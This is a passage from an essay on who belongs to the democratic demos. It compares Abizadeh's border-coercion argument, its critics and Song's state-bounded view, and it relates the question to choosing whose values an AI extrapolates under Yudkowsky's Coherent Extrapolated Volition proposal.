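# Who Belongs to the Demos: All of Humanity, the Citizens of a State, or Those with a Stake in It, and What Each Answer Implies for Whose Values an AI Extrapolates

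## The question of who counts, in democracies and in AI

In democratic theory, the *demos* is the set of people entitled to take part as equals in a democratic decision. Some theorists hold that only humanity as a whole can form a demos without arbitrary exclusions. Others limit membership to the people of a state, the members of a nation, or those with a stake in a polity's future. A similar dispute arises over artificial intelligence. One proposal is that a very capable AI should act on what people would want if they knew and understood more, and anyone who adopts this proposal has to decide which people to include.

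### The boundary problem

In September 2014 Scotland voted on whether to leave the United Kingdom. Residents aged 16 or over could vote if they held British, Irish, Commonwealth or European Union citizenship. A French nurse living in Edinburgh could therefore vote, but a woman born and raised in Edinburgh who had moved to London could not. Nor could her English neighbours, although their country stood to lose about a third of its land. Two years later the United Kingdom held its referendum on leaving the European Union under different rules, and the nurse could not vote, although the question directly affected her future in the country.

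A vote on who belongs to the demos requires an earlier decision about who may vote. Before a vote on whether Londoners may take part, for example, someone must already have decided whether Londoners are on the list of voters. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) recounts that the political theorist Frederick Whelan, who in 1983 named the question of who should belong to the demos *the boundary problem*, concluded from this circularity that democratic theory cannot solve it. In practice, the people already inside decide about the people outside. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes this as the issue of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote" and gives the example of women's suffrage, which began with men voting for it.

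The democratic theorist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had "almost totally neglected" the question of who counts. Most of them took an existing people for granted and asked how it should govern itself. The economist Joseph Schumpeter did answer the question, arguing that every people may define itself however it likes, including by religion, sex or race. Dahl thought this absurd, because it implied that Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and that excluding black citizens did not make the American South any less democratic. His examples show convincingly that an exclusion can be undemocratic even when the insiders approve of it. But these are easy cases, in which the excluded people lived their whole lives under the government in question, so they give little help with the woman in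 London.

### Five answers

Five answers to the boundary problem matter most here, and they give different electorates for the Scottish vote.

| Answer | Who belongs to the demos | Who would vote on Scottish independence |
|---|---|---|
| All-affected interests principle | Everyone whose interests the decision affects | People in Scotland, in the rest of the United Kingdom, and abroad where the split would change their trade or security |
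| All-subjected principle | Everyone subject to a political power, on many versions to its coercion | Everyone living under British law, whatever their passport |
| State-bounded demos | The people of a territorial state | Voters across the whole United Kingdom |
| National principle | The members of a nation | Scots, including those in London |
| Stakeholder principle | People whose autonomy and well-being depend on the future of a particular polity | Settled residents of Scotland, and probably some emigrants |

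Defenders of each answer could dispute the right-hand column. Secession is especially awkward for the view that the demos is the citizens of a state, because the voters are deciding which states will exist.

Dahl did much to popularize the all-affected interests principle. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw how far it might reach. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) retells his story of a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results affected them so much. The all-subjected principle, which Song calls the coercion principle, sounds narrower, but how narrow it is depends on what subjection means. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) distinguishes being forced to act by threats of sanctions from being addressed by commands that claim authority.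 Some theorists think a state coerces foreigners too, for instance at its borders. Read broadly, either principle leads towards an *unbounded demos*, whose membership has no limit in principle, so that nobody is excluded merely for being a foreigner.

Song defends the state-bounded demos against both principles. The political theorist Rainer Bauböck developed the stakeholder principle. *Who Should Decide?* doubts that any general principle is adequate, and argues that who should have a say depends on the particular practice and the values behind it.

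### Interests, rights and votes

A person can count in a decision without having a vote. Decision-makers may owe it to her to weigh her interests, which means treating the effects on her as reasons for or against what they do. They may owe her the protection of her rights, which limit what a decision can do to her however the interests add up. They may also owe her a vote, which gives her a share in making the decision. The French nurse had no vote in 2016, but it would still have been wrong for the British government to ignore what leaving the European Union would do to her, and worse to imprison her without trial.

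People affected by a decision often have a claim to be considered in it but no claim to help make it. *Who Should Decide?* takes up the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of someone choosing whom to marry. The rejected suitors may be deeply affected, and they have a claim to some sensitivity about their feelings, but not to a say in the choice. Children have interests and rights but almost nowhere have a vote, although by Baum's figure about a quarter of the human population is under 15. Fung and Gray mention intermediate forms of influence, such as the standing to speak at a council meeting and legal duties on officials to review how their decisions affect others.

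People arguing about the demos often slip from one of these claims to another. Song complains that theorists conflate the moral equality of all human beings with the political equality of a demos's members. A person can believe that a Peruvian's life matters as much as a Scot's and still think the Peruvian should have no vote in Scotland. Anyone arguing for a wider demos has to show why giving outsiders consideration and rights is not enough without a vote.

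### What Fred wants

The AI side of the problem begins with a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who gives him box A does what he asked but does not help him. In one sense, then, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his *volition*, and distinguishes it from his decision, which is to ask for box A.

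*Extrapolated volition* is what a person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more like the person they wish to be. In the example of the boxes, the extrapolation is short because Fred lacks only one fact, and he would agree with his better-informed self once he saw inside. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of learning to answer, and by then he might have changed so much that his present self would not recognise him.

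*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is the proposal that an AI act where the extrapolated volitions of humankind agree. Yudkowsky defines it, in terms he admits are poetic, as what we would wish for under four conditions. The first is that we "knew more", as Fred would about the boxes. The second is that we "thought faster", which he extends to thinking better. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week's thought. The third is that we were "more the people we wished we were". If Fred intends to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, the murder drops out of his volition. The fourth is that we had "grown up farther together", so the extrapolation includes people's influence on one another instead of modeling each person in isolation.

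The word "together" presupposes a group. Who is in the group affects which volitions the AI combines, and may also affect what each member comes to want, since members learn from and argue with one another.

### Coherence and majorities

*Coherence*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is strong agreement among extrapolated volitions, not countered by strong disagreement. It depends on how firmly people hold their wishes as well as on how many hold them. In his example, 60% of humanity has a minor, muddled preference and 10% has a strong, unmuddled preference against it. A preference is muddled when it contradicts itself, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one but complain if he didn't. The 60% would easily win a referendum, but under CEV the 10% might block them, though that wouldn't mean the 10% got their own way.

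The amount of agreement required also varies with what the AI would do. Yudkowsky wants the AI to need less consensus to prevent something than to steer humanity towards one particular future, and to leave a matter alone where there is no agreement. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki article on the proposal, contrasts being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would oppose on reflection, with pizza toppings, on which people may continue to differ. It adds that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals could prevail if most people did not care much either way.

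Yudkowsky does not give a formula for this. He calls the quantities ad hoc, and later in the same essay he reclassifies his rules about coherence as features of a society that CEV might produce, which may or may not belong in the AI's starting design. The rules also don't guarantee much to a minority. He concedes that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc and 20% another, the larger bloc might vote to disenfranchise the smaller.

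No one has built CEV. Yudkowsky wrote that his essay describes what he wants, not how to do it, and Arbital considers the target far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. Recent work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals, mostly does not adopt CEV. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026), which prefers a fixed minimum of honesty, competence and predictable rules, objects that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem.

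The question of membership would remain even if everyone dropped CEV, because a democratic process for choosing an AI's norms also needs a demos. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates the technical problem of making an AI follow norms from the problem of choosing them, and examines the dispute over whether experts or a democratic process should choose.

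### Whose volitions?

The story of Fred does not settle who else's wishes an AI should consult. The same procedure could in principle be applied to one person, the staff of a company, the population of Scotland or all of humankind. The *extrapolation base* is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. The designers must choose this set, because the idea of extrapolation does not determine it. Yudkowsky chose humankind, mainly to be fair and to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. Arbital specifies all humans now alive.

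"Everybody" is a vague instruction. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed cases it leaves open: embryos and fetuses, people who are brain-dead or in a permanent vegetative state, patients with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, the higher animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials. He also asked whether each hemisphere of a split-brain patient, whose two halves of the brain no longer communicate normally, should get its own weight. None of these cases depends on nationality. They are borderline cases for a group that starts from all of humanity, whereas a government building an AI for its own citizens would start from a much smaller group.

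Bostrom suggested starting with the adults alive when the AI is created and letting their extrapolated volition decide whether to admit anyone else. Yudkowsky would likewise let extrapolated humanity decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Baum objects that designers cannot leave this decision to the extrapolation, because the answer may depend on who was in the starting base, just as women's suffrage depended on an electorate of men. The objection would be much weaker if every reasonable starting base led to the same final one. Yudkowsky allows that different starting designs might or might not converge.

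### The demos and the extrapolation base

Baum compares the question of whose views an AI should count to the boundary problem in democracy, and the two problems are closely alike. A demos and an extrapolation base are both sets of individuals whose wills a procedure combines into one decision, and someone has to choose the set before the procedure can run. A *species-wide base*, which contains all living humans, corresponds to a global demos, and a *bounded base*, which is limited to one nation, state or community, corresponds to a bounded demos.

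Exclusion could do more harm under CEV, however. A foreigner without a vote in Scotland can still rely on Scottish courts, human rights treaties and usually a government of her own. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV's starting design because he thought programmers who did so would be imposing their own choices on humanity. If an AI of that design extrapolated only some people's values, it would weigh everyone else's interests and protect their rights only as far as the included people would want after extrapolation.

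Being included in an extrapolation base gives a person less than a vote does. A voter hears arguments, makes some of her own, and can help remove a government she dislikes. A member of an extrapolation base need not do anything, or even know that the base exists. Yudkowsky accepts that between human beings Fred's refusal should be final once Fred has heard the argument, but he thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. He hoped that direct voting would take over as people grew wiser. Until then, he guessed, CEV might work from a statistical picture of humankind with nothing like individual votes, though he would have liked to know that his own choices played some part. An accurate prediction of what someone would want may protect her interests well, but it does not make her one of the people who decided. Arguments for membership that rest on protecting people therefore apply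 more easily to an extrapolation base than arguments that rest on the value of self-government.

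## The case for an unbounded demos

Most of a state's laws govern its residents, who can at least in principle take part in making them. Border laws are unusual because they also govern people outside the state, who have no vote on them. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh builds the best-known argument for an unbounded demos on this fact in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He argues that people who already accept democracy at home cannot consistently let a state close its borders on its own authority.

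### The border argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Coercion invades a person's autonomy.
2. Democrats hold that coercive political power is legitimate only if the people under it can actually take part, as free equals, in justifying it.
3. A state's border controls subject outsiders as well as members to coercion.
4. So a state owes democratic justification for its border controls to outsiders as well as members.

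The first premise rests on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy. An autonomous person can form and pursue projects, has an adequate range of valuable options, and is independent, meaning that nobody subjects her to their will by coercion or manipulation. Coercion always invades her independence, and sometimes it also damages her mental capacities or leaves her too few options. Travellers lose a route whether a landslide or soldiers block the road, but only the soldiers impose their will on the travellers.

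The second premise separates democrats from liberals, as Abizadeh uses the words. A liberal asks whether a law could be justified to all people, given their interests and their standing as free and equal, and an enlightened autocrat's laws could pass that test. A democrat also wants the people subject to the law to have a real part in making it. Abizadeh leaves open whether they should vote directly or through representatives, but he rules out a system in which a permanent majority outvotes a permanent minority without giving it reasons.

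Abizadeh expects the most resistance to this premise's assumption that "the people under it" means everyone, not just every citizen. He defends it by raising two problems for the opposite view. The first is Whelan's circularity problem, that no vote can settle who may vote. The second is what Abizadeh calls the *externality problem*. Drawing a line between members and nonmembers exercises power over both, and it denies the nonmembers a say in that exercise of power. He concludes that a theory with a bounded demos built into it is incoherent. He instead starts from an exercise of power and asks who is under it, rather than starting from an existing people with a will of its own, an idea he also attacks in its nationalist form.

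"Incoherent" is probably too strong. Nili (2017), in *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform*, points out that nobody calls John Rawls's theory of justice incomplete for assuming, rather than deriving, that governments owe citizens equal respect. A democrat could likewise take the boundary of the demos from some other part of morality. James, in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, notes that monarchs and imperial conquerors drew most borders, and that democracy came later, as a response to existing states' power over their subjects. This history explains why democrats began with a state's own subjects, but it doesn't show that they may stop there. The externality problem remains, because states still exercise power over outsiders through those borders.

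### How a threat coerces

Border guards plainly coerce the people they detain, but the third premise covers far more people, including a Zambian woman who has never thought of leaving Zambia. Abizadeh needs a careful account of coercion to show that she too is coerced.

He distinguishes being *subject to* coercion from being *actually* coerced. Suppose a state threatens to imprison a woman if she enters without permission. On his definition, the threat subjects her to coercion when it involves physical force against her and meets four conditions:

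- the state communicates to her that it will imprison her if she enters;
- she believes that entering and going to prison would be worse than doing neither, which gives her a reason to stay out;
- the state makes the threat because it expects to give her that reason;
- she believes that the state can carry out the threat and means to.

She is actually coerced only if she also stays out partly to avoid prison. But Abizadeh thinks that a state owes her a justification as soon as she is subject to the threat, whether or not it changes what she does. His model is the law against murder, which threatens everyone. Citizens who would never kill still have a say in that law. So he counts four groups of Mexicans and Zambians as subject to United States border coercion: those whom guards stop by force, those who stay away for fear of punishment, those who cross illegally and succeed, and those who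 never wanted to come.

In a later exchange, *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (Abizadeh, 2010) sets out three ways states coerce people. State agents use force directly, by pushing people back or locking them up. Laws authorize force, as when section 25 of Canada's Criminal Code allows officers to use as much as they need to enforce the law. Laws also threaten punishment, such as life imprisonment for murder under section 235. A threat has to reach the person threatened, but an authorization can coerce someone who doesn't know about it, because even a secret order to use force against her puts her at the mercy of armed agents.

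The universal claim depends on that last point more than Abizadeh acknowledges. By his own conditions, Uruguay's entry rules cannot threaten a farmer who has never heard of Uruguay. If the rules coerce him at all, they do so because Uruguay has agents with orders to stop him from entering.

The argument also covers fewer laws than the phrase "unbounded demos" suggests. One reader worried that on this definition a Nigerian law against gay sex in Nigeria would coerce an American who never goes there. Abizadeh answers that such a law is directed at people in Nigeria, whereas a border law is by its nature directed at outsiders too. Few other laws are, though he mentions the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, with which the United States threatened foreign companies that traded with Cuba. On this ground, foreigners can therefore claim a say in border policy and a few similar laws, but not in Nigeria's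 criminal code. If one country controlled a powerful AI, the question of who is subject to it would arise much more widely.

### Borders without a world electorate

Abizadeh's unbounded demos consists of the people to whom a state must justify its power. They need not all vote on the same things, and he does not propose a single electorate of eight billion people who vote on everything. He acknowledges that a *global demos*, meaning a world people with its own institutions, does not exist. He offers the unbounded demos as a standard for judging how far existing democracies fall short, and compares it to the standard by which women could call an all-male electorate undemocratic before any state had given them the vote.

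The standard allows borders. The border between Ontario and Manitoba, for example, is open and under the joint control of federal institutions. Abizadeh rejects control by one side alone, unless the other side has had a part in granting it. A border policy could be legitimate if citizens and foreigners decided it together, or if institutions in which everyone had a part gave the decision to particular states, for reasons addressed to all. In the second case, a state might have much the same powers over entry as it has now.

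Abizadeh would not give everyone an equal say. He would give the weakest rights to foreigners for whom entry has little value, more to those for whom it is a valuable option, still more to those who need it to have an adequate range of options, and perhaps the most to citizens. He suggests starting modestly, for instance with a joint body of the United States and Mexico, or by giving Mexicans a right to take part when the United States makes border policy. But someone has to decide how much say each person gets, and Song argues that everyone subject to coercion would seem to need an equal right to help make that decision. If she is right, a world electorate would still be needed, at least for that one decision.

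Abizadeh also tries to show that the usual reasons for having borders count against closing them unilaterally. He considers five:

| Reason for having borders | His answer to unilateral closure |
|---|---|
| They let different ways of life flourish | A way of life that nobody can join gives outsiders no option |
| They spread power and so guard against world tyranny | People can escape a tyranny only if other states let them in |
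| They let people share a state with those they prefer | Would-be members have preferences too |
| Smaller units give each person more control | Where control over membership is at issue, outsiders' control counts as well |
| They protect minorities from permanent majorities | Some closure may be justified, in limited circumstances |

For the third reason, he imagines five groups of equal size and only two states. A and B want to live together without the rest, and so do D and E. C wants to join D and E. If D and E must admit C, then A, B and C all get what they want. If the decision is left to D and E, they will refuse, C will have to live with A and B, and only D and E will get what they want.

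His answer to the first reason is weaker. On Raz's account, autonomy requires only an adequate range of options. A woman in Lyon with plenty of good lives open to her in France loses little autonomy if she cannot settle in Japan, and a distinctive Japanese way of life still gives Japanese people something to choose. When borders are closed, diversity among countries loses most of its value for people whose own country offers them too few good options, but much less of its value for everyone else.

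### From possible effects to everyone

The political theorist Robert Goodin argues for a demos that includes everyone, using an argument that does not rely on coercion. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), he found that the obvious way of applying the all-affected interests principle is circular. In the Scottish independence referendum, for example, a vote to stay would change little for people in England, but a vote to leave would break up their country. Whether the vote affected them therefore depended on the result, which depended on who could vote.

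Goodin's solution, as Song explains it, is to count everyone whom the decision might *possibly* affect. He includes every possible outcome of every question that might get onto the ballot, which gives virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. The group is that large in large part because he counts questions that might be asked as well as the one that is. A more cautious version would include only the people whom either answer to the actual question could affect. For Scotland, that would bring in the English and many foreigners, but far from everybody. The drawback of this version is that whoever writes the question also chooses the voters.

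In the more recent *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) relies on facts about the world instead. Electorates have followed geography, he argues, because people who live near one another used to have the most frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with one another, so it made sense for them to make common rules. He imagines closed communities, something like Japan just before Commodore Perry's ships arrived, where the people nearby, the people affected and the people subject to the law would all be the same. Trade, war and the dumping of farm surpluses have since separated these groups, and so have laws under which states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency, for piracy and for terrorism. Such laws extend the all-subjected principle well beyond the border rules Abizadeh relies on.

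This version would let outsiders vote on fewer matters. Goodin allows that a state's laws may affect distant people too rarely to justify giving those people a vote on every law. He suggests letting them vote on particular kinds of law, as federal systems divide matters between levels of government. He had already drawn a similar line in *Democratically Binding* (2011), where ideally anyone could vote, but there would still be limits on what voters could decide.

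Nili doubts that Goodin's argument depends much on the boundary problem. Goodin values votes largely as a way to serve people's interests, and his concern for everyone's interests seems to come from a general belief in impartial morality. Someone who shares that belief can want fairer trade rules without settling who belongs to the demos. The vote is also replaceable on this view. If a treaty or a court protected Mexican farmers better than votes in American elections did, it would serve the same purpose.

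### Humanity as a tribunal for contested boundaries

The political scientist Hans Agné (2008) argues in *We the People and the Others* that a people cannot found a state democratically if only its own future members take part. Appealing to an older nation only moves the question back to how that nation came to include the people it did. Unanimity among the founders doesn't help either, because outsiders can object that the group should have been different. An open invitation to join is also not enough, because if a group controls land to which you have a just claim, its willingness to admit you does not settle that claim. You might have wanted to use the land alone or with others.

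Agné concludes that everyone in the world should have the same opportunity to consent to each political order, or to demand a justification for it. He rejects the objection that foreigners have no business in the founding of a country, arguing that nobody is a foreigner to a people that does not yet exist.

He admits that this standard is extremely idealized, since no state could win the consent of every person on earth. In practice, he asks whether a founding gives as much autonomy as possible to as many people as possible, inside the new state and outside it. In the hardest cases, where two groups dispute who should belong to a state, he would let outsiders decide, because including either group in the vote would take a side. Agné (2010) is more inclusive in *Why democracy must be global*, arguing that where disagreement about a boundary persists, decisions can draw legitimacy from global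 procedures equally open to everyone capable of contesting them.

A tribunal of outsiders solves the circularity but has serious drawbacks. If the British and Scottish governments had failed to agree on who could vote in the 2014 independence referendum, Agné's earlier procedure would have given the decision to people who were neither Scottish nor English, knew little about the dispute, and would not have had to live with the consequences. Outsiders are often not neutral either. In Kosovo, which Agné discusses as a case of foreign state-building, the United States and Russia backed opposite sides. The more inclusive version of the procedure includes the parties, but it faces Song's objection to every global demos, that so large a body could not sustain political equality. Agné's proposal is most attractive where some outside body is going to intervene anyway, as the United Nations did in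 East Timor, and the open question is whether that body is accountable to anyone.

### Coercion or prevention

The philosopher David Miller disputes the third premise. Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, distinguishes coercion from prevention. Coercion forces someone to do a particular thing, while prevention stops her from doing one thing but leaves others open, which need not undermine her autonomy. In his example, Jane tells Peter that she won't go out with him if he picks a certain Thai restaurant, though she will go anywhere else. On this view, border controls prevent rather than coerce, so although they may restrict would-be migrants' freedom, they don't give them a right to a democratic say. Miller makes an exception where prevention leaves someone without an adequate range of options. Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, identifies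 this as one of two distinctions Miller uses to support a state's presumptive right to exclude immigrants who are not refugees.

Abizadeh changes one detail of the example so that Jane will kill Peter, or lock him up, if he goes to the Thai restaurant. She has coerced him even though he can still go to every other restaurant. The law against murder likewise rules out one kind of act and leaves almost everything else open. If such laws merely prevent, and prevention needs no democratic justification, then most criminal law and much property law would need none either. Abizadeh also quotes Miller's earlier work against him. In 1989 Miller criticized the economist Friedrich Hayek for treating avoidable punishments as no coercion at all, and argued that a person who changes her behaviour because of a threat has been coerced even if the punishment never comes.

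Abizadeh has the better of this exchange, and James, who rejects Abizadeh's conclusion, agrees that preventive laws are coercive. *Dangerous Daydreams Political Philosophers and Immigration Control* (2024), on the Blog of the APA, objects that philosophers who defend restrictive controls tend to imagine them without the means of enforcing them, such as the separation of children from their families at the United States border in 2018. Miller could condemn that policy and still defend gentler controls, but those also need someone to stop people who try to cross anyway.

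James thinks the argument is weakest at the words "subject to". He imagines two masters, each of whom threatens to punish his contented servant if she leaves. The first master coerces his own servant but not the other master's servant, who has never thought of coming to him. James also describes cycling past the maximum-security prison in his town. Its guards and walls are coercive, and visitors must undergo searches and background checks, but none of this coerces him unless he tries to get in or a court sends him there. Border law likewise extends abroad to people applying for visas in their own countries, but no further. He argues that a threat must be credible to coerce, so a threat that nobody could carry out against you does not coerce you.

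This is a good objection to the claim about everyone in the world. Guards would still use force against a cyclist who broke into the prison, so the disagreement is partly over whether readiness to use force counts as coercion before anyone does something to trigger it. Abizadeh can say that the law against murder coerces peaceful people in the same way. James can answer that peaceful people are within reach of their own police every day, while a Zambian at home is not within reach of American police. Even if James is right, the third premise remains true of everyone who applies, travels or stays away after being refused. A demos made up of those people would be smaller than humanity but would still extend across every border.

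### Does coercion earn a vote?

States coerce many people to whom hardly anyone would give a vote. A tourist is subject to her host's criminal law while she visits. An army that repels an invasion uses far more force against foreigners than any border guard does, yet it doesn't owe the invaders a say in defence policy. Abizadeh treats the rights of tourists as a separate question, so the invasion shows more clearly that coercion alone doesn't entitle someone to a vote. It also matters who has a right to what, and an invader is trying to take what belongs to others, while most migrants are looking for work, family or safety.

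Wellman, in *The Democratic Case for Open Borders*, questions whether political coercion is legitimate only under the democratic control of everyone it coerces, and appeals to citizens' freedom of association. As Nili summarizes him, people may use force to protect things over which they have a privileged position, such as their property, without asking the people they keep out. Miller had used a similar example of a neighbour who keeps trying to get into his house. Abizadeh replies that a householder need not hold a vote on each intruder because the law of trespass already permits her to keep him out, and the intruder has a say in making that law. James objects that this misses the analogy, in which the house stands for the state. But the difference between the cases helps Abizadeh, because the householder and her neighbour share a legislature, while a state and the foreigner it excludes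 do not. For Wellman's argument to succeed, citizens must have a right over their territory that does not depend on law made by a shared legislature and is strong enough to override even desperate claims to enter. Nili, citing the philosopher Michael Blake, doubts that freedom of association is that important.

James proposes a narrower rule, under which a state owes someone a vote only if she is subject to its coercion indefinitely and not by choice. This excludes the tourist, who chose to come and will soon leave, and supports votes for immigrants who have settled. James applies the rule to border controls by assuming that border coercion should normally be brief. But the exclusion a border guard enforces can last a lifetime, even if the encounter is brief. A man whom every rich country has refused for thirty years, and who did not choose where he was born, seems to meet James's test.

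Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that a state acts wrongly when it turns someone away. A law can be right even if it was made undemocratically. A dictator's ban on murder is one example, and a border closure during an epidemic, on which no foreigner voted, might be another. To call border policy democratically illegitimate is to fault how it was made. It would take further argument to show that officials may not enforce it or that migrants may ignore it. James reads the argument as letting everyone disregard coercive border laws, which goes further than its conclusion.

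Nili draws a different consequence, which he thinks nobody should accept. Suppose laws have authority because everyone under them had an equal say. If unilateral border control denies billions of people the say they are owed, it violates equality on an enormous scale. A legal system that practises racial segregation cannot appeal to equality to demand that citizens obey its other laws when they think them unjust. By the same reasoning, no state that controls its own borders could make that demand, even for its tax law. But Abizadeh treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so on his view a democracy with unjustified border laws could keep much of its authority over its own taxpayers. He would then need to explain how much authority it loses, which the 2008 paper doesn't do.

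More broadly, Nili doubts that the question of the demos is the right place to look for reasons to change the world. He argues that the needs of poor and oppressed people already give strong reasons to let them in, whoever belongs to the demos. Likewise, no one needs a theory of the demos to see that a racist immigration law is wrong. He seems right about such cases, but many others are less clear, such as how many workers a country should admit or whether it may require migrants to learn its language. People will disagree about what morality requires in those cases, and someone has to decide.

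### A refused migrant

Chanda, a Zambian engineer, applies to live in Canada, and Canada refuses her. In one version, she has a good job in Lusaka, and South Africa and Botswana have both offered her visas. In another, she has fled political persecution and no other country will take her. She faces the same threat of force under Canadian law in both versions.

For Abizadeh, therefore, Canada owes her a say in both versions, but a much larger one in the second, where she needs entry to have an adequate range of options. Canada might still refuse her under a fair joint procedure. Miller would give her no say in the first version, but his exception for inadequate options would apply in the second. Oddly, if South Africa and Botswana withdrew their offers and her life at home fell apart, Canada's refusal would turn from prevention into coercion even though Canada had changed nothing. Each country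 could also point to the others as the option she still had. James would require little justification in the first version, since she chose to apply and can withdraw. In the second, he would require reasons that treat her as a free and equal person, and democratic rights if she later settled in Canada long term. He notes that even defenders of a community's right to close its borders accept that refugees may enter.

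In the second version, Chanda first needs somewhere to live. A say in Canadian border policy would not meet that need, and might take years to change anything. But people in her position currently have no part in writing the rules that decide who counts as a refugee. Abizadeh objects that this leaves foreigners' rights dependent on citizens' goodwill. A body that represented refused applicants when Canada revised its entry rules would give them some protection that did not depend on goodwill. This would be much less than a vote in Canadian general elections, which the border argument does not entitle her to.

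## The case for bounding the demos by the state

Unlike Abizadeh, who starts from a state's power and asks whom it reaches, Song starts from what people need to govern themselves as equals. Song argues that neither a demos of all humanity nor one that changed with every decision could meet those needs, and that at present it is mainly states that meet them. Her reasons are democratic, so they do not depend on a nation's right to preserve its culture or on the mere fact that states exist.

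### Political equality and solidarity

Song thinks Whelan's circularity problem is insoluble only if democracy is just a procedure. The reason for using the procedure is that nobody is intrinsically superior to anyone else, and that reason can help settle who votes as well as how they vote.

Song considers political equality part of democracy itself, so a country without it is to that extent undemocratic, even if it holds regular elections. Political equality requires equal rights, such as the vote and free political speech. Song includes freedom of religion because a majority that suppresses someone's faith disregards reasons that person finds compelling, and so denies their standing as an equal. People also need equal opportunities to influence decisions. A cleaner with two jobs has the same vote as a banker, but she has less money to give to campaigns, less time to read a tax bill and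 less help understanding it.

Song treats solidarity, meaning that people care somewhat about one another's interests for their own sake, as a means to political equality. Someone who gives up a position to reach an agreement has to expect that others will do the same for her another time. Solidarity also supports redistribution. A well-paid engineer may vote for unemployment insurance out of self-interest, since she could lose her job, but self-interest gives her little reason to pay for food stamps or housing subsidies she will never use. Without such programmes, poorer citizens have less chance of taking part in politics. Song does not say whether solidarity has to come from a shared nationality or could come from shared principles. Her point is about people who must argue and pay taxes together, so it may not apply to an AI that only extrapolates what they want.

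### Too many voters, or different ones each time

Song objects that the all-affected and all-subjected principles lead to an electorate that is either enormous or unstable. In an electorate of eight billion, she expects weaker solidarity, more complicated issues and less reason for any one person to take part. Dahl was sympathetic to the all-affected interests principle, but he had warned that an association big enough to satisfy it might not allow "even a faint approximation to equal participation".

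However, size alone does not make votes unequal, since eight billion voters could each have the same tiny share of power. Song also needs to show that in very large electorates, ordinary people stop paying attention and leave politics to those with money and organizations behind them. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

The problem of stability arises even when the electorate is small. Suppose Austria plans a dam on the Danube. If everyone affected may vote, the electorate includes farmers and fishing crews in Hungary, Serbia and Romania. A reform of Austrian schools a month later would need a different electorate, and a change to asylum law would need another, spread over several continents. Tracing a policy's effects across borders, before anyone has adopted it, is much harder than tracing a neighbour's damaged crops to a factory's smoke, as courts sometimes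 do. Song predicts that people would spend most of their energy fighting over who may vote instead of over the dam.

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, explains why changing electorates are bad for equality. In a single vote, the majority usually gets what it wants and the minority gets nothing. Over a long series of votes among the same people, each person can expect to win more often than not, as long as the same majority doesn't win every time. A Romanian farmer who votes only once, on the dam, and loses has no later vote to make up for it.

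Some theorists would give people more votes the more they have at stake. Song answers that this hardly reduces the number of foreigners who get a say, and could increase their power. If an American trade decision threatened the livelihoods of many Latin Americans but only slightly changed prices in the United States, Latin Americans would have the larger say.

Someone would also have to apply the test. An agency might decide how far downstream the dam's effects are serious enough to count, but someone must appoint that agency. If Austrians appoint it, they decide whether Hungarians get a vote. The affected people cannot appoint it, because nobody has yet established who they are. Whelan's circle would therefore reappear with each new decision, whereas an established state faces it only when it changes its membership.

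Enforcement could become just as confused if each electorate made laws only for its own members. Two neighbours in Linz might live under different rules, and neither they nor the police could easily tell which rules applied to whom. Letting outsiders vote wouldn't by itself cause this, since Hungarians could vote on an Austrian dam without bringing Hungary under Austrian law. A permanent assembly for the Danube basin, elected by the same people each time, would avoid most of the other difficulties too, so the problem of stability is not a reason to prefer states to every alternative.

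### What states provide

Song's case for the state begins with its ability to secure rights. People disagree about what rights they have and when someone has violated them, and even when they agree, some will not comply. A state has a legislature to define rights, courts to settle disputes and police to enforce the results. It can also tax and spend to make political opportunities more equal.

States have also become places where people trust one another. Song follows the sociologist Charles Tilly, who describes trust as putting something you value at risk from other people's misconduct, mistakes or failures. For example, someone who pays into a public pension for forty years relies on future voters who are still children. She therefore has a strong interest in how well the government works and a reason to take part in politics.

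Finally, with a territorial electorate, representatives know in advance whom they must answer to. A member of parliament who breaks a promise to her constituents must face them at the next election. If the electorate had been formed only for a single decision, such as whether to build a dam, the people she let down might never vote together again and so could not remove her.

Song describes the state's role as historically contingent but morally relevant, so her conclusion is conditional. If trust developed around states because people shared courts, schools and taxes for generations, it might eventually develop around other institutions. Her argument would then be a reason to build those institutions before giving them much power.

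### One state for everyone

A world state would have a fixed electorate and could enforce rights, so it would avoid the problem of stability. Song acknowledges that it need not be a larger version of France. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, who thinks a world state is inevitable, describes one that could leave wide powers to nations and localities and let them keep their armies. Song still gives three reasons against a world state.

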